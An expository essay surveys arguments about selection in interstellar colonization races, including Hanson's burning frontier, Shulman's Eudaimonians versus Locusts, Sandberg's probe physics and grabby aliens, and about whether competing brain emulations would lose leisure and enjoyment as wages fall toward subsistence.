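A lineage keeps its place at the front through its fastest members. Colonists far to the rear have little chance of getting back to the front, so the lineage loses almost nothing if some of them waste part of what they have. Selection against such waste is therefore weak. Suppose a launch leaves a little capital unused and the colonists who remain stop racing. If a few stay at every oasis, all the oases soon develop. If they stay at only a few oases, those develop and then reseed their neighbors, which takes only slightly longer. Either way, the region goes, in Hanson's words, "from dead and empty to lively and full," with Eugene Leitl's squatters owning the interior.

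Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes far more resources than the conqueror would gain, so settlers can keep what they hold. A lineage's share of the interior then depends on its share of the front when the front passed, multiplied by the fraction of oases where it left settlers. In an invented example, one lineage makes up 90% of the front and leaves settlers at one oasis in a thousand, while another makes up 10% and leaves them at one in ten. If their settlements develop equally fast, the second lineage ends up with about 92% of the interior.

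The race for the front barely selects for or against either habit. Hanson calls the surviving strategies "somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on unforeseeable details of how colonists' behavior is encoded. So selection for speed would not leave the universe empty, but it gives no reason to expect a good one. Hanson left out selection among the settlers themselves, which would eventually favor some ways of staying put over others.

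Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, which implies an expected share of at least 0.25%. He thought this would be very good for a forecast so far ahead, and added that he was neither praising nor criticizing the world he described. Some of his assumptions are strong, such as that no seed can cross a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage.

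### Racing first and spending later

Hanson's settlers stay behind more or less by accident, but in 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that colonists could plan to stay behind. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of rich and happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done. But if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

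Shulman expected a nearly even split, mainly because he thought the Eudaimonians could care about welfare without devoting resources to it during the race. They can travel at nearly the maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start using resources for happy lives.

The Eudaimonians do have to carry the intention to produce welfare later, so the argument also depends on this barely slowing them. A probe that can navigate between galaxies and build industry on arrival already carries an AI, star charts and much technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that instructions to produce welfare later would add perhaps a billionth to the stored data. The probes could even carry just an order to obey messages sent after them. Since most of a probe is not data storage, he put the loss of speed at around a trillionth. After the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years,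 the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that chance would produce.

These figures are guesses, but the argument holds even if they are far off. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a probe around a 30-gram replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival. They thought its data storage would weigh little more than a few grams, even at the density of DNA. If the data weighed 3 grams, a billionth of it would be a ten-billionth of the replicator's mass. Even if speed fell in the same proportion, the Eudaimonians would be only one light-year behind after 10 billion light-years.

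The race also has to end, because any penalty becomes decisive if the race goes on long enough. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a civilization slower by one part in a trillion would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would have enclosed it long before then. But the expansion of the universe limits the race by carrying distant galaxies away faster than anyone can follow. Sandberg, in *Space races*, estimates that even a traveler at light speed could reach only galaxies now within roughly 15 billion light-years.

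Finally, Shulman argued that early in the race the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed just as the Locusts do, because winning more territory leaves them with more to use later. As the reachable universe fills up, extra speed wins fewer new colonies, so the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled and could stop well before that. All of this assumes that the instructions survive copying, which Shulman thought much easier for computers than for animals.

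Hanson accepted the argument's logic in a comment. He wrote that whoever controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of what remains unburned, if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else. They must wait to use each oasis until it has fallen too far behind to matter to the race, which he thought required "a lot of foresight and self-control." Someone replied that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient human. The size of the initial share matters just as much, because Shulman's strategy preserves the Eudaimonians' share but does not enlarge it. If they start with 1% of the frontier, they should expect to finish with about 1%.

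### Mutants, invaders and suffering probes

Another commenter doubted that the expected outcome was good at all, because mutant probes might drop the instructions and spread faster. By Shulman's arithmetic, they would gain almost nothing, so selection would barely favor them. But selection would not preserve the instructions either, since probes don't need them to compete. The instructions could decay through copying errors alone, as the eyes of cavefish did according to the neutral-mutation account.

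The commenter also pointed out that colonists who stop to enjoy an oasis must be able to hold it, or they will devote all their resources to attack and defense. Hanson's 2008 chapter and Sandberg's paper both assume that they can hold it. Sandberg argues that owners who can convert matter into energy can credibly threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an invader who wants only resources would lose by attacking. Nobody has shown that this holds in general. Sandberg listed whether an occupied galaxy could keep out replicating probes as an open problem in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014). If it could not, an arms race would follow the race for speed, and colonists who diverted resources to anything else would remain at a disadvantage.

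Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that the need for defense might spoil very patient plans, such as extracting a star system's energy over trillions of years to do more computation as the universe cools. Colonists could still use up their resources quickly on computation.

A commenter raised a different worry, that the race itself might contain more suffering than its winners could make up for. If a probe that runs out of energy feels something like starvation, a strategy that loses nearly every probe (19 out of 20 in the previous section's example) could be horrible. Shulman answered that probes consist mostly of fuel, propulsion and shielding, and that mines and factories do little computing for their size. He added that even if their control programs suffered as much as they could, far more resources would later go to minds created for their own sake. The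 commenter was partly persuaded but still doubted that humans would take much care to avoid causing suffering indirectly. Neither could say whether such programs would feel anything.

### How many generations the race lasts

Selection needs repetition, and colonists who travel in hops of 10 light-years, as in the earlier example, would go through 10,000 generations while crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. Armstrong and Sandberg's colonists would instead launch probes from one solar system straight to every galaxy they could reach. On arrival, the probes would copy themselves and spread to the stars of that galaxy. A LessWrong summary, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, puts the number of reachable galaxies at 116 million at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that starting the whole project would take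 about six hours of the sun's energy output.

In the earlier example, a line that diverts a tenth of its resources dwindles away over many generations, but after two generations it still has 81% of its numbers. If colonization takes only a few steps, even quite wasteful values survive it.

The disagreement is largely about dust, since a large enough grain would destroy a fast probe. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that space between galaxies seems clean enough for a single probe to travel 1,194 megaparsecs, or nearly 4 billion light-years. Inside galaxies, dust can be a few million times denser, which cuts the distance to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. At that range, crossing the Milky Way would take around 30 hops. Better shielding would allow longer hops, but nobody knows how common the larger grains are, and Sandberg put measuring them first on his list of further work. Hanson's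 2008 assumption that million-light-year voyages are unreliable rules out nearly all of Armstrong and Sandberg's launches, since even the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away.

One group could take everything even if the race lasts only a few generations. Sandberg considered two groups who set out from the same place at the same time, each able to see what the other is doing. The group with more resources can send equally heavy but faster probes to all the same targets, so it gets everything. A group with 51% of the resources could shut out one with 49% in a single round of launches, without any selection over generations. This is a problem for Shulman's even split, which assumes that two evenly matched sides would each keep what they reach. The weaker group's best hopes are secrecy, an early start, or concentrating on a few targets.

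Stopping along the way can also help. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival, limited to 0.55c, would take 361 years to fly there directly. But if the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and pools them for a dash, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years and no more than 40. The first group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. He also found that, over intergalactic distances, probes traveling at half light speed reach 86% farther if they stop to accelerate again every billion years. So a competitive expansion might well have more generations than the simplest long-range plan, though still far fewer than Hanson's.

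### What speed costs

A probe's rest energy is the energy its matter would release if converted completely. Its kinetic energy is 0.5% of its rest energy at a tenth of light speed, 15% at half light speed, and about six times its rest energy at 99% of light speed. (The figure of seven that Sandberg gave Muehlhauser for 99% includes the rest energy.) Kinetic energy grows without limit as the probe approaches light speed.

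People in a recent online argument drew opposite conclusions from this. Some held that a racer can always beat a rival by going slightly faster, so competitors will convert nearly everything they have into propulsion. Others held that a small fraction of the available resources would send an enormous number of probes at almost light speed, and that burning the rest would gain practically nothing. For the launch, the arithmetic supports the second view. Over a billion light-years, traveling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9 million years. Increasing the speed to 0.9999c multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves only 900,000 more years.

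Braking can change the result. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes carry the fuel they need to slow down, and the requirement depends enormously on the engine. For a 30-gram replicator, they calculated the following launch masses:

| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
| 80% of light speed | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
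| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kilograms | 1.28 billion tonnes | more than the mass of Jupiter |

Going from 80% to 99% of light speed multiplies the mass by more than 90 million with fusion engines and by 15 with antimatter. Probes might avoid most of this by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field drags against the thin gas of space. Sandberg cited a calculation that such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries.

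*Space races* puts these constraints together for a civilization that can turn matter entirely into energy. If a fraction *f* of its resources goes into the probes themselves and the rest into launching them, their speed is

v = c √(1 − f²)

When half the resources go into the probes, they travel at 0.87c. When 1% does, they travel at 0.99995c, but there are only a hundredth as many probes as all the resources would make. To go faster without sending fewer, colonists have to harvest a larger region first. The region's radius grows slowly, because volume increases with the cube of the radius. Even at an absurdly high speed, where the universe's faint background radiation starts to become dangerous, the radius needs to be only 464 times as large as for 0.87c, which gives 100 million times the volume. Since one solar system is enough for the slower launch, 100 million would be enough for the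 faster one, out of some 10²² stars within reach. Sandberg concluded that his results did not support the view that large-scale settlement would waste significant resources.

Hanson allowed two exceptions. Colonists might send huge numbers of probes because most will hit something on the way. Or, if their probes already travel at the speed limit, they might send extra ones because each has a chance of arriving first.

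The pessimists in the online argument had a toy model that closely resembles the lottery. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each wins a share of it in proportion to what they burn. If player A burns *a* and player B burns *b*, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

Each player does best, given what the other is doing, by burning 0.25 of a galaxy, half of what it started with. They split the second galaxy and finish with 0.75 each, but would have had 1 each if they had agreed to share it. The waste grows with the number of players. If ten players each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, they burn 90% of it by the same calculation.

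The toy model assumes that burning more resources always wins more. That is reasonable for lottery tickets or warships, but not for speed once further gains are tiny. The optimists added that timing limits the waste, because most of the matter in the reachable universe lies between the starting point and the far edge, and by the time colonists have harvested it, the front is too far ahead to catch. The reply was that if probes have a maximum range, colonies in the middle will keep finding fresh targets just within that range. So this dispute also depends partly on how far a probe can safely fly.

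In a gloomier proposal, probes collect matter in flight and use it as fuel without ever stopping. The faster they go, the more matter they throw backward. Later arrivals would find this exhaust hard to use, and perhaps most of the matter in the reachable universe would end up in it. But a probe has to bring whatever it collects up to its own speed. A critic pointed out that at 99% of light speed, a probe swerving toward fuel could easily lose more time than the extra speed would save.

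### Keeping the race to the borders

Despite his results, Sandberg warned that bad ground rules, or none at all, could lead to major waste once colonists are too far apart to enforce an agreement. He also cited an argument that using resources early, instead of waiting for the universe to cool, could reduce what colonists can achieve with them by a factor of 10³⁰.

In March 1998, Wei Dai suggested to Hanson that other colonists in the same area could police claims to unsettled stars, and that they might attack the descendants of anyone who had jumped ahead, wherever they met them. Hanson replied that any effect of property rights would be to slow colonization, so the effort needed to catch someone who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. The police would also have to treat all probes that could not prove their ancestry as outlaws, and the outlaws might not care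 as long as they stayed in front.

Dai's idea of a race confined to the borders came from this exchange. He supposed that colonists with common ancestors might hold large stretches of the front and respect one another's claims. Hanson objected that colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbors.

If a group holds a disc of the front 1,000 light-years in radius and only the colonists within 50 light-years of its edge have to race, about 90% of the disc is spared. Hanson's worry is still serious, though, because neighbors with a lead of 320 light-years, as in the earlier example, could spread sideways and take the stars in front of the slower region. Its interior would then have to race as well.

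In his 2008 chapter, Hanson allowed for something similar to Dai's regions. He thought an intense race might favor "threads", lineages that cooperate along their whole path to keep out predators and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads would suffer congestion only at their surface, and the better-performing ones would slowly take over the front. But this cooperation spreads because it helps a lineage compete in the race. It would avoid wasting seeds on occupied oases, and the colonists would still use the resources they saved to go faster.

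Dai thought that perfect property rights would make the analysis simple. The colonists would divide up the stars before leaving home, and each could then settle their share however suited them best. Hanson said he would not know how to predict the result, because it would depend on what the colonists valued. His forecast is most definite when there are no property rights, which is also when the waste is greatest, because selection alone then determines how the colonists behave.

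### What the sky should look like

A race of this kind could already have happened, so astronomical observations provide some evidence about it. In Hanson's 1998 explanation of the Great Silence, a wave of colonists passed quickly through our part of space and left occasional places, such as our solar system, untouched. They would have ignored anything that repaid investment too slowly, including most starlight. This is consistent with a survey he cited of 230 nearby sun-like stars, in which surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

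The model can also be tested. If it is right, a "wall" of frontier activity should be visible at some distance. Resources that support fast growth should be rarer nearby than we would expect from physics alone, and there may be garbage where they used to be. Astronomers might also find the remains of seeds destroyed in flight. When Leitl asked on the list where the artifacts were, Hanson replied that the colonists might not have stayed long enough to build visible ones. But when he announced the paper ten days earlier, he said it predicted "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds", so a careful search that found no such debris would count against the model.

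Hanson's 2008 revision weakens the explanation much more. If a few settlers stay and fill the interior with life, the race destroys less, and a region that the wave has passed should not look empty. That makes it harder to believe that a wave has already passed through our region. Hanson noticed this problem, and could suggest only that the inhabitants might be hiding from powerful long-distance weapons.

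Hanson (1998) had argued for a different explanation of the silence in *The Great Filter*, months after posting the first version of the colonization paper. He reasoned that expanding life would fill nearly every usable niche, visibly alter the places it settled, and soon resettle any colony that failed. The silence would then mean that no such expansion has begun anywhere we can see. On this reasoning, at least one step between dead matter and interstellar colonization must be extremely improbable, and it may still lie ahead of us.

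Hanson's later work on "grabby aliens" still assumes visible, lasting expansion, but explains the empty sky by our position as observers. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, define grabby civilizations as ones that expand at a common speed, visibly change their territory, and last until another such civilization displaces them. The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. Suppose life must pass *n* hard steps to reach our level, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to *Tⁿ*. With *n* = 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since many stars will far outlive the sun, most advanced life should appear long after today.

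Grabby civilizations would explain this by setting a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, there is no empty space left for a species like ours to arise in, so any species that sees an empty sky must be early. And if they expand fast enough, their colonists arrive soon after their light does. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half light speed would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. At 0.9c, it would be visible for about 110 million years. A civilization that fast would already have colonized most of the places from which it could be seen, preventing observers from evolving there.

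From these assumptions, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They infer that these civilizations expand quickly because we see none of them, whereas the 1998 model derived high speed from selection at the front. The later model does not cover what the colonists consume or whether their lives are worth living. It assumes that the interior stays occupied and visibly altered, which is closer to the crowded interior in the 2008 chapter than to the deserted one in the 1998 paper.

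According to *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), a universe mostly filled with civilizations but empty around us is in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that our location is not special. The paper adds that astronomers could in principle test the idea by looking for civilizations far beyond our galaxy.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion must be visible. If machines spread without capturing the light of whole galaxies, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had considered a milder version, in which alien territory looks only subtly different and expands more slowly. In that case, astronomers should find its borders as long circular arcs across the sky. For expansion that is even harder to see, the 2026 paper favors searching for weak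 signals and for objects left nearby, and it mentions an earlier proposal to look for alien artifacts in photographs of the Moon.

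## Copied minds, falling wages and the loss of leisure

Uploads could compete with one another on a single planet as soon as they existed, whereas a colonization race has to wait for starships. Bostrom described such a world in a scenario he named All-Work-And-No-Fun. Its workers may well be conscious, but they might leave the most copies by doing "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", repetitive work that raises output by a tiny fraction. People enjoy humor, love, games, art, dancing and friendship because a taste for these things was adaptive for their ancestors, but Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that it will stay adaptive.

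His argument runs through several parts of the chapter. Put in order, the steps are:

1. People today have far fewer children than they could, because evolution has not fitted their desires to modern conditions.
2. Uploading would remove the biological limits on how fast minds can multiply.
3. If nothing else restrains copying, the number of uploads will grow faster than the resources they need.
4. Average income will then fall until it barely covers the cost of running an upload.
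5. Uploads that spend part of their income on enjoyment will lose ground to uploads that spend everything on competing.
6. A world left to the tireless competitors would lack most of what makes life valuable.

The first five steps are empirical, although most of them concern a technology that does not exist, and the last is a value judgment. Hanson accepts most of the empirical steps but disputes the value judgment.

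### An evolutionary disequilibrium

A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman with the same aim would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this, because people want sex and enjoy raising children but have no great desire for descendants as such. Couples in rich countries also have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved under conditions that no longer exist.

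If technology and society froze in their present state, he thought, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to birth control. Culture might produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, with nine children per woman, would grow 4.5-fold each generation if every child grew up and had a family of the same size. A group growing at that rate could go from one person in a million to about three quarters of the population in ten generations if everyone else merely replaced themselves. But every child in each generation would have to stay in the group and keep its customs, over some 250 years, which is a demanding condition.

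Bostrom also cited smaller differences in reproductive fitness within ordinary populations. Catholic women had about 20% higher fitness than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These differences matter for evolution only if they are inherited, and he cited some evidence that genes influence fertility.

Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the most fertile customs have not already taken over because recent technology has changed so fast that a practice suited to one stage has no time to spread before the next stage rewards something else. If technological change slows or stops, selection will have enough time to spread these customs. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected selection to catch up even without such a slowdown, because uploads would reproduce fast enough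 to keep up with a changing world.

### Copies against the speed of light

In his third step, Bostrom compares the growth of resources with the growth of population. Colonists who spread in all directions at light speed occupy a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so they reach new resources at a rate proportional to t². An unrestrained population grows exponentially, like e^t, which eventually overtakes any power of t.

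If uploads doubled their numbers once a year, far more slowly than Bostrom thought possible, one upload would become 2^200, or about 10^60, in 200 years. A sphere expanding at light speed for that time would contain roughly 10^5 stars, at the density of stars near the sun, so each star would have to support about 10^55 uploads. The sun contains around 10^57 atoms, which would leave about a hundred atoms for each upload.

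Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 1% a year, a rate the human population has exceeded, 10,000 years of growth would multiply a population by about 10^43, and the galaxy has only a few hundred billion stars. Sustained growth would reach this limit even without uploads, though much later.

Incomes could also fall long before anyone left the solar system. Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. Even if the economy doubled every four weeks, average income would fall if the number of uploads doubled every week. After four weeks, 16 times as many uploads would share twice the output, so each would have an average of one-eighth of the former income. Bostrom added that a welfare program would soon go bankrupt if it guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying.

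The arithmetic shows that such growth must end, but not that poverty must end it. A government might limit copying (a later section discusses who could enforce that), or uploads might choose to make fewer copies. Hanson asked which of two limits the population would reach first. At a values limit, almost no capable upload thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. At a subsistence limit, uploads could not cover their expenses on a lower wage. Few people today who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed fixed, growth would stop early and leave everyone fairly comfortable. But Hanson expected selection to remove this reluctance.

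### How far wages would fall

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far above that minimum, she may even agree to a copy that starts life owing the price of its hardware.

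Suppose an hour of computing for one upload costs $1. One uploaded lawyer will not work for less than $5 an hour, while another, equally good, will accept $2. Copies of the first stop multiplying when the wage falls to $5, but copies of the second keep multiplying until it reaches $2, and by then the first has to find other work. A handful of people like the second lawyer would be enough to lower wages across the profession, unless they colluded to keep them up. Wages could also fall in trades that no upload had trained for, because an investor could lend an upload the money to learn.

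More workers reduce wages only if something else they need is in short supply. In a footnote, Hanson suggests a standard model in which output is a product of powers of labor and capital. With illustrative powers, it looks like this:

Y = L^0.6 × K^0.4

*Y* is output, *L* is labor and *K* is everything else that goes into production. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, so it is proportional to (K/L)^0.4. If copying multiplies labor a thousandfold and capital stays the same, the wage falls to about a sixteenth of what it was. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage stays the same.

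Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the same condition to AI systems that can replace human workers. Wages fall toward the cost of sustaining labor if production requires something scarce that investment cannot quickly expand. Sustaining a machine probably costs less than keeping a human alive. Bostrom's expanding sphere implies that something will eventually be scarce, but how soon wages fall depends on how fast factories can produce the other things workers need.

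The model also shows how a society can be rich even if its workers are poor. With a thousand times the labor and the same capital, total output and the income of capital owners are both 63 times as large. Hanson thought that people who never uploaded could stop working and still get steadily richer if they had spread their wealth across many assets instead of relying on wages. A tax on uploads could compensate those who hadn't diversified, but he noted that if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

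Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops this scenario and estimates wages. He expects nearly all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once the competitors for jobs include ems made from a thousand people and engineers have found a thousand useful adjustments to emulated minds. The economist Bryan Caplan criticized much of the book in Econlib (2016) and found its forecast of monthly economic doubling close to absurd, but he accepted its reasoning about wages. He wrote that the Malthusian model has been a colossal failure for biological people for centuries, but that it "finally comes into its own" once minds can be copied like software.

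Cheap copying would also remove most of the extra pay that talented people earn now, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. Employers who now hire few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. All this assumes, as the book states, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing.

### Enjoyment as an expense

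Falling incomes matter to Bostrom's argument because they strengthen selection against enjoyment. Suppose an upload's hardware costs 1 unit and its hobby costs 0.1. If it earns 10 units, it can spend 8.9 on new copies, about 1% less than the 9 available to an upload without the hobby. If wages are only 1.1 units, the hobby uses up the entire surplus, and the hobbyist can make no copies.

We can estimate how long this takes with the replicator equation. Suppose uploads with no hobbies double every month, the growth rate Hanson chose for the em economy as a whole, and hobbyists grow more slowly in proportion to their smaller surplus. At the top of Hanson's wage range, where pay is four times the cost of hardware, hobbyists would take about 50 years to shrink from 99.9% of the population to 0.1%. If pay were only 10% above the cost, they would take 20 months. Hanson suggests very tentatively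 that the whole em era might last only a year or two. Small pleasures could easily outlast an era that short at the higher wage, but would be nearly gone by its end at the lower one.

In his 1994 article, Hanson argues that selection over many rounds of copying favors upload lineages that get the greatest long-term return on everything they invest in, including new copies, new skills and leisure. Lineages that are reluctant to copy lose out. Those that copy wildly because they like having many copies are numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. Hanson therefore did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Rest or amusement that makes an upload work better is a sound investment, and the "frills" that disappear are those that add less to productivity than they cost. Whether Bostrom's fifth step is true of a given pleasure therefore depends on how that pleasure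 affects later work, which can't be inferred from the theory of selection.

Bostrom distinguished two ways the eudaemonic agents could lose ground. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers on property that nobody takes from them, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. He doubted that they could protect themselves forever against richer and more numerous competitors. Even if they could, he thought the result would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up matter and energy that could have gone to more meaningful purposes.

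### Who gets copied, and how they live

Selection in Hanson's em world begins before anyone is copied, with the choice of whom to scan and whom to lend money to. Investors want their loans repaid, so they would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, which would have the same effect as blind selection but faster. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. Hanson gave a lower figure in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, where he said most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans. They would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions.

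Ems would also be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. (A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so its day passes in less than a minute and a half.) In their time off, they could relax in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings, and they need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion. An em whose skills had gone stale after a few subjective centuries could retire and run slowly. Hardware costs are roughly proportional to speed, so slow retirement is cheap per calendar day, but each subjective hour costs about as much as before.

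Most of the work, though, would fall to ems with no time off. A "spur" is a copy that comes into existence for a short task, often one that takes a subjective hour, and then ends or retires. An ordinary em that works 12 hours a day needs two hours of computing for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours needs three, while a spur needs only one. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts the computing needed by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learned is lost if it ends rather than retires.

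Spurs reduce leisure in the em world far more than long hours do. If an em works 12 hours a day and sends out a hundred spurs for an hour each, sleep and leisure take up half of its own day but only about a tenth of the combined time that it and its spurs experience. Each spur would still have all the original's memories, including its evenings off. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as a part of their lives they have chosen not to remember. In 1994 he compared such an end to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much, and predicted that selection would favor uploads who see it that way.

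Caplan thought that Hanson had underestimated the effects of selection. In much of the book, Hanson reasons that ems will behave as people do in similar situations, because they are copies of people. Caplan argued that if employers can choose from all of humanity, they will copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Analogies with ordinary people would then be misleading, and the em world would look much more like All-Work-And-No-Fun.

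Hanson, by contrast, expects ems to tend to be married, religious, extraverted and agreeable, because people with those traits are more productive now. He also doubts that anyone could strip down an emulated mind very far, since nobody in his scenario understands brains well enough to do more than adjust them. He expects ems to have weaker inclinations toward things like art, sex and parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He expects some amusements to do well, since ems might sing together more than people do now, and work teams under pressure would tease and insult one another. Hanson and Caplan disagree about whether the best workers are people with full lives or people without them, and the answer could differ between an office today and a market where anyone can be copied.

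### Copies that accept deletion

In Hanson's world, individual ems bargain with employers and lenders. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what would happen if emulations formed "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members don't care about their own survival and are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Such a group could save the state of a worker at its most alert and start every short task from that state. After each task, it would delete the copy and use the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over on tasks shorter than an hour, because human performance varies so much with fatigue, boredom and distraction. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.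 Regular deletion would also keep values stable, since no copy would live long enough for its loyalties to change.

Each of these methods works best with members who don't mind being deleted, and Shulman thought that people like that already exist. Some philosophers hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which a copy provides. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveler dies. He noted that the question covers only a person's future self, not copies that exist at the same time. But an upload might also accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would value them all equally, so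 it would want them to care about each other.

With wages near subsistence, a modest advantage would be decisive, because the more productive lineage could outbid others for computing hardware until emulations that wanted to go on living could no longer afford to. Shulman expected superorganisms to make up most of an unregulated population for this reason, and he thought a country that banned them might fall behind one that did not. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If an aggressor lost 90% of its inhabitants in winning a war, people who cared about their own lives would see that as a catastrophe, while a superorganism would see it as routine deletion and replace the lost copies using hardware taken from the enemy.

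Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of these gains without any special loyalty. An em could agree, before its copies existed, that each would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, without needing to share one set of values. Making minds share values also has drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a clan that keeps resetting to a single version loses much of what its members learn. Evolution has also long been adapting people to loyal teamwork, so he suspected that pushing them further would weaken other abilities, such as mental agility.

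The two agree on most points that affect leisure. Under either contracts or group loyalty, much of the work goes to copies that exist for an hour and never rest. But in Shulman's version, unlike in a perfectly competitive market, a superorganism could stop copying itself before its own numbers drove wages to subsistence, and keep the profit. He had in mind more experiments or "other projects", which could include enjoyment for as long as the group kept its lead over its rivals.

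### Play and art as costly signals

Bostrom's evolutionary disequilibrium cannot explain why people dance, joke and write poetry, because people did such things even in the Stone Age, when they had no obvious use and human desires presumably suited the conditions. The usual explanation is that these activities advertise qualities that others cannot observe directly. The biologist Amotz Zahavi called this the handicap principle. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to people in *The Mating Mind* (2000), where he argued that art, humor and much else in human nature evolved through mate choice. Hanson takes a similar view of art, which he described in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* as roughly "impressive things that are hard to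 do" and have little other purpose.

Display is common in nature, so it might also survive among uploads, along with play and art. Bostrom could not rule this out, but he gave three reasons not to count on it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. Finally, many displays that use a lot of resources have no value in themselves.

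Asexual reproduction would remove only some of the reasons for display. Bostrom's own account includes signals of status, the quality of one's allies and readiness to fight, all of which could matter to creatures that never mate. Uploads would compete for jobs, loans and business partners. Hanson also expects ems to keep wanting romance and sex because they inherit human minds, although he thinks some might suppress the desire.

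Cheaper proof is the more serious threat. A display is a reliable sign of a quality when it is worth its cost only to those who have the quality. Suppose that a good job is worth 10 to a worker, and that a display of talent costs a gifted worker 6 and a mediocre one 15. Only gifted workers will make the display, so employers can trust it. Now suppose that an auditor charges 1 to inspect a worker and always catches pretenders. Gifted workers will pay the auditor instead and save 5. Mediocre workers still gain nothing by pretending, but the display no longer serves a purpose. Bostrom pointed out that lenders already prefer bank statements to designer suits and Rolex watches.

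Uploads would be unusually easy to check. Shulman imagined testing copies exhaustively in staged situations, and an employer could hire one copy for an hour before ordering a thousand. Hanson expects ems to show off less than people do, partly because they are poorer and partly because the members of a few large clans know each other so well. But he allows that clans might pay young ems to do something impressive, such as composing a symphony, that a million older copies could then brag about without having to do the same themselves.

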